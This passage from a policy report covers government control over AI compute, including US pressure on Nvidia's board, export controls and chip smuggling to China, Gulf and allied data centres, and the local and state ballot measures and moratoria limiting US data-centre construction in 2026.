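A president can also influence a company without using any of these legal powers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned in November 2026. On 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, said the board had decided not to reinstate him. Five days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Observer. They said information from government officials had convinced them that his return posed no risk to national security.

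Trump took credit for the decision. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC, as quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had helped make the president's case to the directors.

The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia. One of the three, a Trump administration official, said the government could have forced the company to shift more of its production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied the report, saying the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior officials had made such a proposal. Attack of the Fanboy, which relayed the Post's account, said it was unclear whether anyone had mentioned the idea to Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's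 thinking said the directors didn't see the discussions as a threat.

The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the law, told the Post that its text doesn't support tying Nvidia up in government contracts either. He thought export controls would have applied pressure more effectively.

It is hard to tell how much the government's pressure mattered, because the directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply, and more than 200,000 people had signed a letter supporting Huang. Trump said the falling stock market had "probably" affected his own thinking, so the White House was under pressure too.

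Informal pressure is hard to check because there may be no order for a court to review. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration which officials had spoken to the board and what they had told it. Rozenshtein had similarly argued months earlier that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

### What holds these powers back

Allocation under Title I is the strongest of these powers on paper, but presidents have hardly used it for decades. The powers in regular use are narrower. Agencies place priority orders, utilities take land for power lines, and the Energy Department hands out money from the Title III fund. That fund totals $1 billion, or 2 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

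Courts can block an unlawful order within days, but a company that refuses to obey in the meantime risks prosecution. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest while it asks a judge to pause the order. Judges might also disagree, as they did over Sable's pipeline.

Congress has more direct control, because the Act expires unless legislators renew it. In September 2026, Congress extended the Act through a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). Warren will soon chair the Senate Banking Committee (The Free Press Journal, *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*), which oversees the Act's funds. She could use the renewal to demand tighter limits on allocation, although the president could veto them.

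The government also depends on the companies it might want to command. When Trump invoked the Act for munitions in June 2026, he used a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government. A Pentagon official said it sometimes needed the "collective wisdom of all the assembled companies", according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI compute may require even more cooperation. In the Korean War, officials could send rationed aluminium to a different factory, but a cluster of 100,000 chips is of little use without the software that divides work among the chips and the engineers who keep the cluster running. A priority order to their employer doesn't prevent those engineers from resigning.

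## Which countries get compute, and who decides?

About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate dates from October 2026, relies on customs records, and includes the chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI had estimated that China accounted for 15 percent of the performance of known AI clusters in May 2025, and the US for about three-quarters. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't necessarily show that China has lost ground since then. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on the cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is known about China's computing infrastructure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a paper for the Carnegie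 Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that the European Union had less than 5 percent in 2025.

Most countries have no large cloud data centres with AI chips at all. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, examined nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market. They found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 were spread over 33 countries, which fall into two groups:

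- 24 countries hosted chips powerful enough to train advanced models.
- Nine hosted only weaker chips, which are better suited to running finished models.

Every other country had none. In earlier work the same researchers called the three groups the Compute North, the Compute South and the Compute Desert. Their count leaves out private sites such as SpaceX's Colossus II. It also doesn't measure size, so a country with one modest training cluster falls in the same group as the United States.

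### Hosting and owning

A country can host a data centre without controlling it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore ask where data centres are, who owns them, and which country's companies supplied their chips. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya, for example, has an American owner and probably uses chips from an American company.

The same gap exists throughout the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough to give a government control.

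The host government can still tax and inspect the data centre, require the operator to keep certain data in the country, and cut off the electricity. But the owner decides which models run there and when they get updates, and may also have to obey its home government. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data from American cloud companies wherever they store it.

The European Union is trying to close this gap with its Cloud and AI Development Act. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the act's four tiers of rules, which require more European ownership for more sensitive work. American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services that give customers more control over their data and computing. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase domestic control, but often rearrange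 a country's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

### Export controls as a way of rationing chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which countries may buy advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

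Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were going. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect two days later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

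The Trump administration has since decided many cases by bargaining. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, for 25 percent.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January, and BIS now reviews H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

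Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number that American customers have received. This limit probably rules out the largest sales that critics feared. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. To sell China three million, Nvidia would first have to ship six million to American customers, who are now mostly buying newer chips.

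Actual sales seem to have been very small. China's government can also limit imports. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast for the following quarter.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained American computing power without a licence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number is very uncertain.

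Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One method adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The other uses the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially. But both rely on some of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

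Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If each H100-equivalent cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 80,000 of them, or an eighth of the median estimate. Some of the difference may not come from smuggling, since countries often record goods differently when they pass through a third country.

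Renting was easier than smuggling because it was generally legal. BIS had advised that a cloud company that only provides computing capacity doesn't export anything to its customer. As of May 2026, Chinese companies could rent even Blackwell chips without limit, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, but stressed how uncertain this was. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about 2 million inside China. The two estimates use different data, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much China rents.

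### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule against remote access through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or the other restricted countries. This threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

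At 16-bit precision and 30 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would need nearly three years to match the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold can therefore run small models and experiments but can't train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A developer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to use them for one large training run.

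The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia switches its chips from local customers to a large Chinese one, it needs permission from the US government, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

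Exporters now also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Amazon can therefore get chips more easily in those five countries than a local cloud company.

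The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had previously supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes this point and also describes signs of a split within the government, since BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing who ultimately owns their customers. Because the rule controls chips sent abroad, it may not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

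### China has the power but not the chips

China's government has far more control over electricity than the US government does. State-owned companies run the grid, and the government can plan power lines and data centres together, override local opposition and direct state banks to lend. In 2022 it began a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", choosing eight regions for national computing hubs. Several are in the west and north, where land and energy are cheap.

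China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, against 4,300 TWh in the United States. This supply helps it run chips that need more power for the same computing capacity, such as those at Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in one of the Inner Mongolian areas that the programme favours. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the figure for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

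China has more than enough electricity to make up for this inefficiency. At Horinger's efficiency, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 (1.743 million H100-equivalents) would draw about 3.7 GW, compared with OpenAI's 1.9 GW. The extra 1.8 GW would use less than 16 TWh a year, or 0.2 percent of China's generation. Inner Mongolia and two other provinces have also cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025.

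But China would first need chips for more than 21 sites the size of Horinger, which has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus II, the world's largest AI data centre. At Horinger's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion, those sites would cost nearly $140 billion. Money alone wouldn't be enough to get the chips, because Huawei will produce, by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

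One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it about 99 times as much computing in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would have about as much as Nvidia but only 11 percent of Nvidia's computing.

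The Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion. It can decide which Chinese company gets a scarce chip or a site near a power line, but it can't order ASML to sell it the most advanced lithography machines, which China needs to make better chips.

### The Gulf's energy and Washington's chips

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, ruling families control most of what a data centre needs apart from the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, brother of the UAE's president, is the country's national security adviser and chairs the AI company G42 and the state-backed AI investment fund MGX. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs the Public Investment Fund and its AI company, Humain. The two governments also own the main utilities and much of the land.

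Officials in the UAE can tell state utilities to serve AI projects first, but this saves little time compared with the US. A large data centre in the UAE typically takes about 22 months from approval to operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The average is 24 months in the US and 42 in Germany, and the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13.

Both countries were among the 40 or so that already needed US licences for advanced chips. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, is a planned 1 GW cluster and an example of how control can be divided among many parties.

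| What the project needs | Who provides or controls it |
|---|---|
| Site and buildings | G42, which is building the cluster |
| Electricity | The UAE government and its state-owned utilities |
| Chips | Nvidia, with a US export licence |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Use | Mainly US companies, with a smaller share for G42 |

The last row is the least certain because it is based on a draft agreement, which Reuters reported in May 2025. The draft would have given G42 a fifth of the chips and US companies the rest. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts.

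In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Abilene site ran about 100,000 chips of the previous generation on roughly 200 MW. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's planned power. The campus would need further authorisations as it grows, and Washington could change the terms each time.

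Saudi Arabia has announced three sites of 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW, according to a Europe 2031 forecast of regional compute. The Gulf may struggle to power all its planned data centres. One campus in Abu Dhabi would use up to 44 TWh a year at full power, more than 5 percent of the electricity all the Gulf states generated in 2023. Data centres in the region are also at risk of attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE.

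The three systems ration different things.

| | Scarcest input | Who controls it | What the government can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electricity at a usable site | Utilities, grid operators, states and local governments | Chip exports |
| China | Advanced chips and memory | US licensing officials, foreign suppliers and Huawei | The grid, data-centre regions and much of the finance |
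| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Permission to import chips | The US government | Energy, land and investment funds |

Each government has the most control over something it already has in relative abundance, so the Gulf states have offered Washington energy and money in exchange for chips. No comparable deal is available to China for the best chips.

### Should democracies build together?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build much more of its AI infrastructure in allied democracies. They think American power supplies and local opposition will limit construction at home, and that relying on the Gulf would put a vital technology in a war zone, under governments with close ties to China. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Together with the United States and India, the allies generate far more electricity than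 China. The paper proposes that they approve each other's projects quickly, invest jointly in critical minerals, and share safety research and reports of AI incidents.

Their main evidence is a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. They estimate that a one-year delay would cut the US site's $10 billion lifetime value by about $550 million and move it from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Doubling the price of electricity would cut its value by $441 million. They conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections and stop subsidising a lucrative industry.

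The ranking depends heavily on assumptions about revenue. The model assumes the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at first, or $24 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $10 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips and higher rents explain some of the difference, but if rents fell, a delay would cost much less. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the data centre's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the general pattern more than any single figure.

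A more basic objection is that hosting data centres may give allies little power, because they would still depend on American chips, American owners and regular updates to American models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede this dependence, but argue that a country with even a few percent of the world's compute could do real damage by taking it offline, much as an oil exporter can by cutting supply. An ally could probably make that threat only once, because cloud companies would then build their next data centres elsewhere and Washington could refuse to license more chips.

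Allies also have reason to doubt Washington's promises. In less than two years it issued a worldwide licensing scheme, abandoned it, and then imposed licensing requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, within days of announcing the rule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find allies' worries understandable but consider American technology and capital indispensable. They may be right, but an ally that cannot do without American technology and capital would have little leverage if the terms changed again.

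The safety argument is harder to judge. The paper claims that a clear democratic lead would ease the pressure to cut corners, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. But China might respond to a widening gap by taking more risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to change where data centres are built without speeding up construction overall. While chips are scarce, a new site in Finland may take chips that would have gone to Abu Dhabi or Texas. But once chips are plentiful, faster permits in a dozen countries would mean more compute in total.

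## Can voters and local governments limit the build-out?

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side that favoured limits won 40 of them, according to a count by the US election-tracking website Ballotpedia, cited in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

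Other totals differ because of their timing. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 33 new restrictions by the morning after the election, before every town had posted results. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) gives 47 measures, which matches Ballotpedia's total for the year so far. That total includes six votes from before November, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

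| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, including bans on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved six-month halts | 3 |
| Approved other rules on zoning, voter consent or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezonings, a new land use or negotiating terms that would have helped developers | 6 |
| Took the side of limits in non-binding votes | 9 |

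Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Voters in four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). That much power could run about 23,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. Lawyers writing for developers in National Law Review say the threshold allows what the public sees as a normal data centre but excludes hyperscale campuses. Critics reply that the threshold relies on outdated figures for average data centre size and may be hard for a town to measure.

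Some measures limit land or water instead. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. One Kansas measure puts a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

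### What the vote in Piqua can stop

Meta planned a 1.4 GW campus in Piqua, a small city in western Ohio. If all that power went to computing equipment, the campus could run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. About 67 percent of voters backed a city charter amendment banning data centres. They also removed the mayor and two other commissioners from office, according to Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects.

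A charter is a city's basic law, so the next commission can't repeal the ban by ordinance. It would have to persuade voters to amend the charter again. Meta's project could survive the ban, because state law may protect approvals the company already held. But Meta would still need cooperation from a city government whose members have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over data centres.

Piqua accounts for most of the capacity at stake in the local votes. Cleanview estimates that the measures directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 GW, counting only projects with a reported size. That equals about 3 percent of the 56.7 GW of data centres under construction nationwide. The votes may have a larger effect by influencing officials elsewhere who must decide on similar projects.

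Another Ohio vote had a much narrower effect. In the village of Ashville, about 82 percent of voters rejected the terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the data-centre company EdgeConneX. But a state body, the Ohio Power Siting Board, decides on the project's 800-megawatt gas plant. Local organisers could only hope that the board would take notice of the vote.

City councils can act without a ballot, usually by adopting a moratorium, a temporary halt on new approvals or construction. Boise, Idaho, did so a week after the election, although it had no applications for very large data centres. Memphis rejected an 18-month halt in a tied vote in October, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. In December, Denton, Texas, stopped new approvals for 90 days to rewrite its rules, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

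Opposition can also end a project before any final vote. In September the developers of a $580 million data centre in Prosper, Texas, withdrew hours before the town council was to discuss it. The planning commission had voted 7–0 to recommend that the council reject it.

### State orders and campaign promises

Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause on new data centres. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total. The 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less at risk because the pledges target new projects.

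Much of this capacity is only loosely planned. Texas accounts for 88.4 of the 158.6 GW, but by September its grid operator, ERCOT, had placed only 66.4 GW of large-customer projects in the top tier of its connection study. Some of the projects blocked by a pause would not have been built anyway.

Most of the pauses are still promises. The position in early December was:

| State | In force | Promised or proposed |
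|---|---|---|
| New York | Halt on new hyperscale data centres, by the governor's order of July 2026 | Bill for a one-year halt on state environmental permits at 20 megawatts and above |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals since August, with no sign that it has ended | Governor-elect wants a halt on all new approvals until new laws pass |
| Georgia | No statewide halt | Governor-elect promises an executive order pausing construction |
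| Ohio | Local bans and caps | Governor-elect backs a "conditional moratorium" |

New York's legislature passed its data centre moratorium bill in June, and on 2 December it was still on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Besides halting permits, the bill would require large data centres to pay for all the grid upgrades they cause and get a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, as National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* explains. It also orders a statewide environmental study within 18 months, but the halt would last only 12 months, so permits could resume six months before the study is due.

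Critics of New York's bill for a one-year data centre moratorium told BTPM, in *Lawmakers urge Hochul to sign one-year data center moratorium* (2026), that it would take decisions away from local communities. A statewide halt does override a town that wants a data centre. Local halts can also pass where a statewide one fails. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month state moratorium in April, according to Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026), and in November Maine voters approved three local halts.

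In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered two pauses. On 3 August he called for an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency's automated system still issued some construction permits, and the agency later suspended 17 of them.

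Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift his pause once voting ended. Ten days after the election, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect nearby communities, and permitting resumed. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT is due to report by 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss the results a week later.

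Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. She can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). New laws must pass the state Senate, where Republicans have a 19–12 majority, and would generally take effect only in September 2027. Twenty-three senators from both parties already back a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centres, which is one of her aims.

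Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised to pause construction by executive order, but it isn't clear that the order would survive a court challenge. Republicans keep a narrow majority in the state Senate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Keisha Lance Bottoms makes history as Georgia governor* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties had proposed limits on data centres earlier in the year, but none passed.

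Democrats also won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, giving them three of its five seats. From January, the new majority can examine the company's future requests for power plants and higher rates. One new member, Shelia Edwards, supports Bottoms' freeze. The old commission had already approved some 10,000 megawatts of new capacity, much of it for data centres. Kristin Phillips of Emory University expects the commission's decisions to change immediately but household bills to change slowly, according to Mother Jones' *Democrats will dominate Georgia utility regulator for first time in 30 years* (2026).

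### When a project is safe from new rules

A vested right legally protects a landowner's project from later changes in the rules once the project has gone far enough. States differ on how far that is. California's Supreme Court held in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976) that to get a vested right, a developer normally needs a building permit and must have done substantial work in reliance on it. Avco had spent more than $2 million but had no building permit, so it lost.

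Ohio protects developers earlier. Under *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), an owner whose building permit application complies with the current zoning can generally hold the city to that zoning, even if the city changes it before deciding on the application.

Suppose three companies plan 500-megawatt data centres on neighbouring plots when the city bans them.

| Stage when the ban takes effect | Under California's rule | Under Ohio's rule |
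|---|---|---|
| Has a permit and has built the foundations | Protected | Protected |
| Has applied for a permit that fits the current zoning | Not protected | Probably protected |
| Needs the city to rezone farmland first | Not protected | Not protected |

The third company has no protection in either state because it asked the city to change the rules, and the city was free to refuse. Two neighbours could therefore pay the same price for their land and apply in the same month, but only one would be allowed to build.

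A legislature can set a different cutoff for which projects are exempt. New York's bill exempts every project that has started construction. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution expects little to change for projects that are under construction or already have the zoning they need.

A right to build doesn't guarantee permission to run a power plant or connect to the grid. Most of Project Jupiter, OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, is already under construction, but its gas plants still need an air permit. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to hold any new permits for the project to the "highest standards". OpenAI could end up with a legally protected building and too little electricity to run it.

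Vested rights also favour developers who get their permits early. Texas resumed issuing environmental permits on 16 November, nine weeks before Hinojosa takes office. She had said her moratorium would apply to "any new permits". One of the first approvals went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. A competitor whose application is still pending in January may face a halt that SpaceX has avoided.

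### Who gains when building stops

A legal briefing for developers in National Law Review cites early market commentary that finished, fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable. If towns stop new ones, the owners of existing sites face less competition and may charge higher rents, so a halt intended to restrain the AI industry could enrich the companies that already own data centres.

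A halt may also leave ownership more concentrated than it would otherwise have been, depending on who would have built the blocked sites. Suppose newcomers own 2 GW of a market's 10 GW of data centres, and companies plan to add another 5 GW. A halt would keep the newcomers' share at 20 percent. Without the halt, their share would rise to 33 percent if they built 3 GW of the addition, but fall to 17 percent if they built only 0.5 GW.

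Recent history looks more like the second case. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose in 2024 and 2025 while construction boomed. Stopping new buildings might slow that trend, though owners could still put more efficient chips into existing ones.

But a halt can shift bargaining power even if shares don't change, because it removes some of the alternatives that protect an AI developer from higher rent. OpenAI is especially exposed, whereas Google can run what it already owns while it waits. Cleanview finds that all of OpenAI's planned projects are in states whose new governors backed a pause. On election night, Effingham County in Georgia postponed its decision on the site plan for OpenAI's 3.2 GW campus until 17 November.

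Communities also gain bargaining power, because a county that can refuse a project may ask for quieter cooling, payments or a smaller site in return for approving it. In Perry, Ohio, hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives must now provide financial guarantees to the community. Developers can afford to offer a lot, because a year's delay to a 500-megawatt data centre would cost about $5 billion in revenue at OpenAI's 2025 revenue per megawatt. But a town that bans data centres outright gives up the chance to bargain unless its voters later lift the ban.

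A pause also gives officials time to write rules. In Fort Worth, a city commission spent months studying data centres and made 19 recommendations, including cooling systems that reuse water and noise limits suited to the surroundings.

A pause delays the development of AI itself much less. The 56.7 GW under construction is about 30 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, although some of it will serve ordinary cloud customers. A large US data centre takes about two years to go from approval to operation, so a one-year halt on approvals from January 2027 would mostly delay computing power due in 2029.

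### Moving to another state or country

Candidates who supported a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so those states may attract developers. Cleanview also names Utah and West Virginia, Republican-led states that didn't elect governors this year. But cities can still oppose developers even if the governor supports them. Six days after the election, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own moratorium to June 2027.

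A developer that moves must find land and join another queue for electricity, so it may prefer to wait out a short halt. A permanent cap like the one in Oregon, Ohio, gives it more reason to leave. Voters there approved a 25-megawatt limit after the data-centre company Vantage had said it would "seriously consider not being here" if the community didn't want it.

Some projects may go abroad. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, even a one-year delay can make other countries more attractive. Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia the week of the election, though work on a plan of that size must have begun long before the votes. Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing right now". SpaceX is developing them, but they can't yet replace data centres on the ground.

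If projects move elsewhere, local limits change who lives beside the data centres more than how many exist. They reduce the total only if so many places refuse that developers run out of sites with power, or if the cost of moving makes some projects unprofitable. Local opposition disrupted at least 120 US proposals worth nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a research project backed by an AI security company. Its figures don't show how many of those projects reappeared elsewhere.

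### Jobs, taxes, secrecy and campaign money

The industry mainly argues that data centres bring investment to places that need it. Chris Clark, who heads the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, called them "lifelines" for some rural communities and warned that if Georgia stopped a project, it might go to another state.

The number of permanent jobs is in dispute. Oracle representatives have said the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026). The figures may differ because they cover different jobs, for example if one includes jobs with suppliers.

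The tax argument is stronger for the town than for the state. Oracle representatives say Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the campus even after a tax reduction. But Georgia's tax breaks for data centres were expected to cost the state $2.5 billion in 2026, according to a state report that Bunch (2026) cites in *Where they stand*. Georgia could not have collected all of that money, because some companies would have built elsewhere without the tax breaks.

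Residents often can't check such claims because the terms are secret. Georgia Power says its deal with OpenAI will keep a typical household's bill $15 a month lower than it would otherwise be, but the contract was entirely redacted in the public record, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. These can stop land prices from rising before a developer has bought its site, but they keep residents from organising until the plans are well advanced. Hinojosa wants a law banning the agreements, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

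AI companies and their owners also spent heavily on the elections. Musk spent nearly $500 million supporting Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress. About $224 million of his spending went to Texas, including $212 million for the Senate candidate Ken Paxton, according to New York Times figures that Mesa cites. An earlier Reuters report, published in CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, put the spending on Paxton at $158 million. Musk also supported Abbott, who lost.

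This is weak evidence that money can't buy approval for data centres. Musk has many political interests, and most of his Texas money went to a federal race, while the state controls the permits. The New Republic reports that AI companies gave millions to candidates of both parties in Ohio, which could give them access to whoever wins. Republican senator Jon Husted still lost there after his opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers".

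### What voters were choosing

In an exit poll by NBC and the polling firm SSRS, 76 percent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. In NBC polling, 56 percent also said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question asked about AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't show whether people were thinking of their electricity bills or of AI itself.

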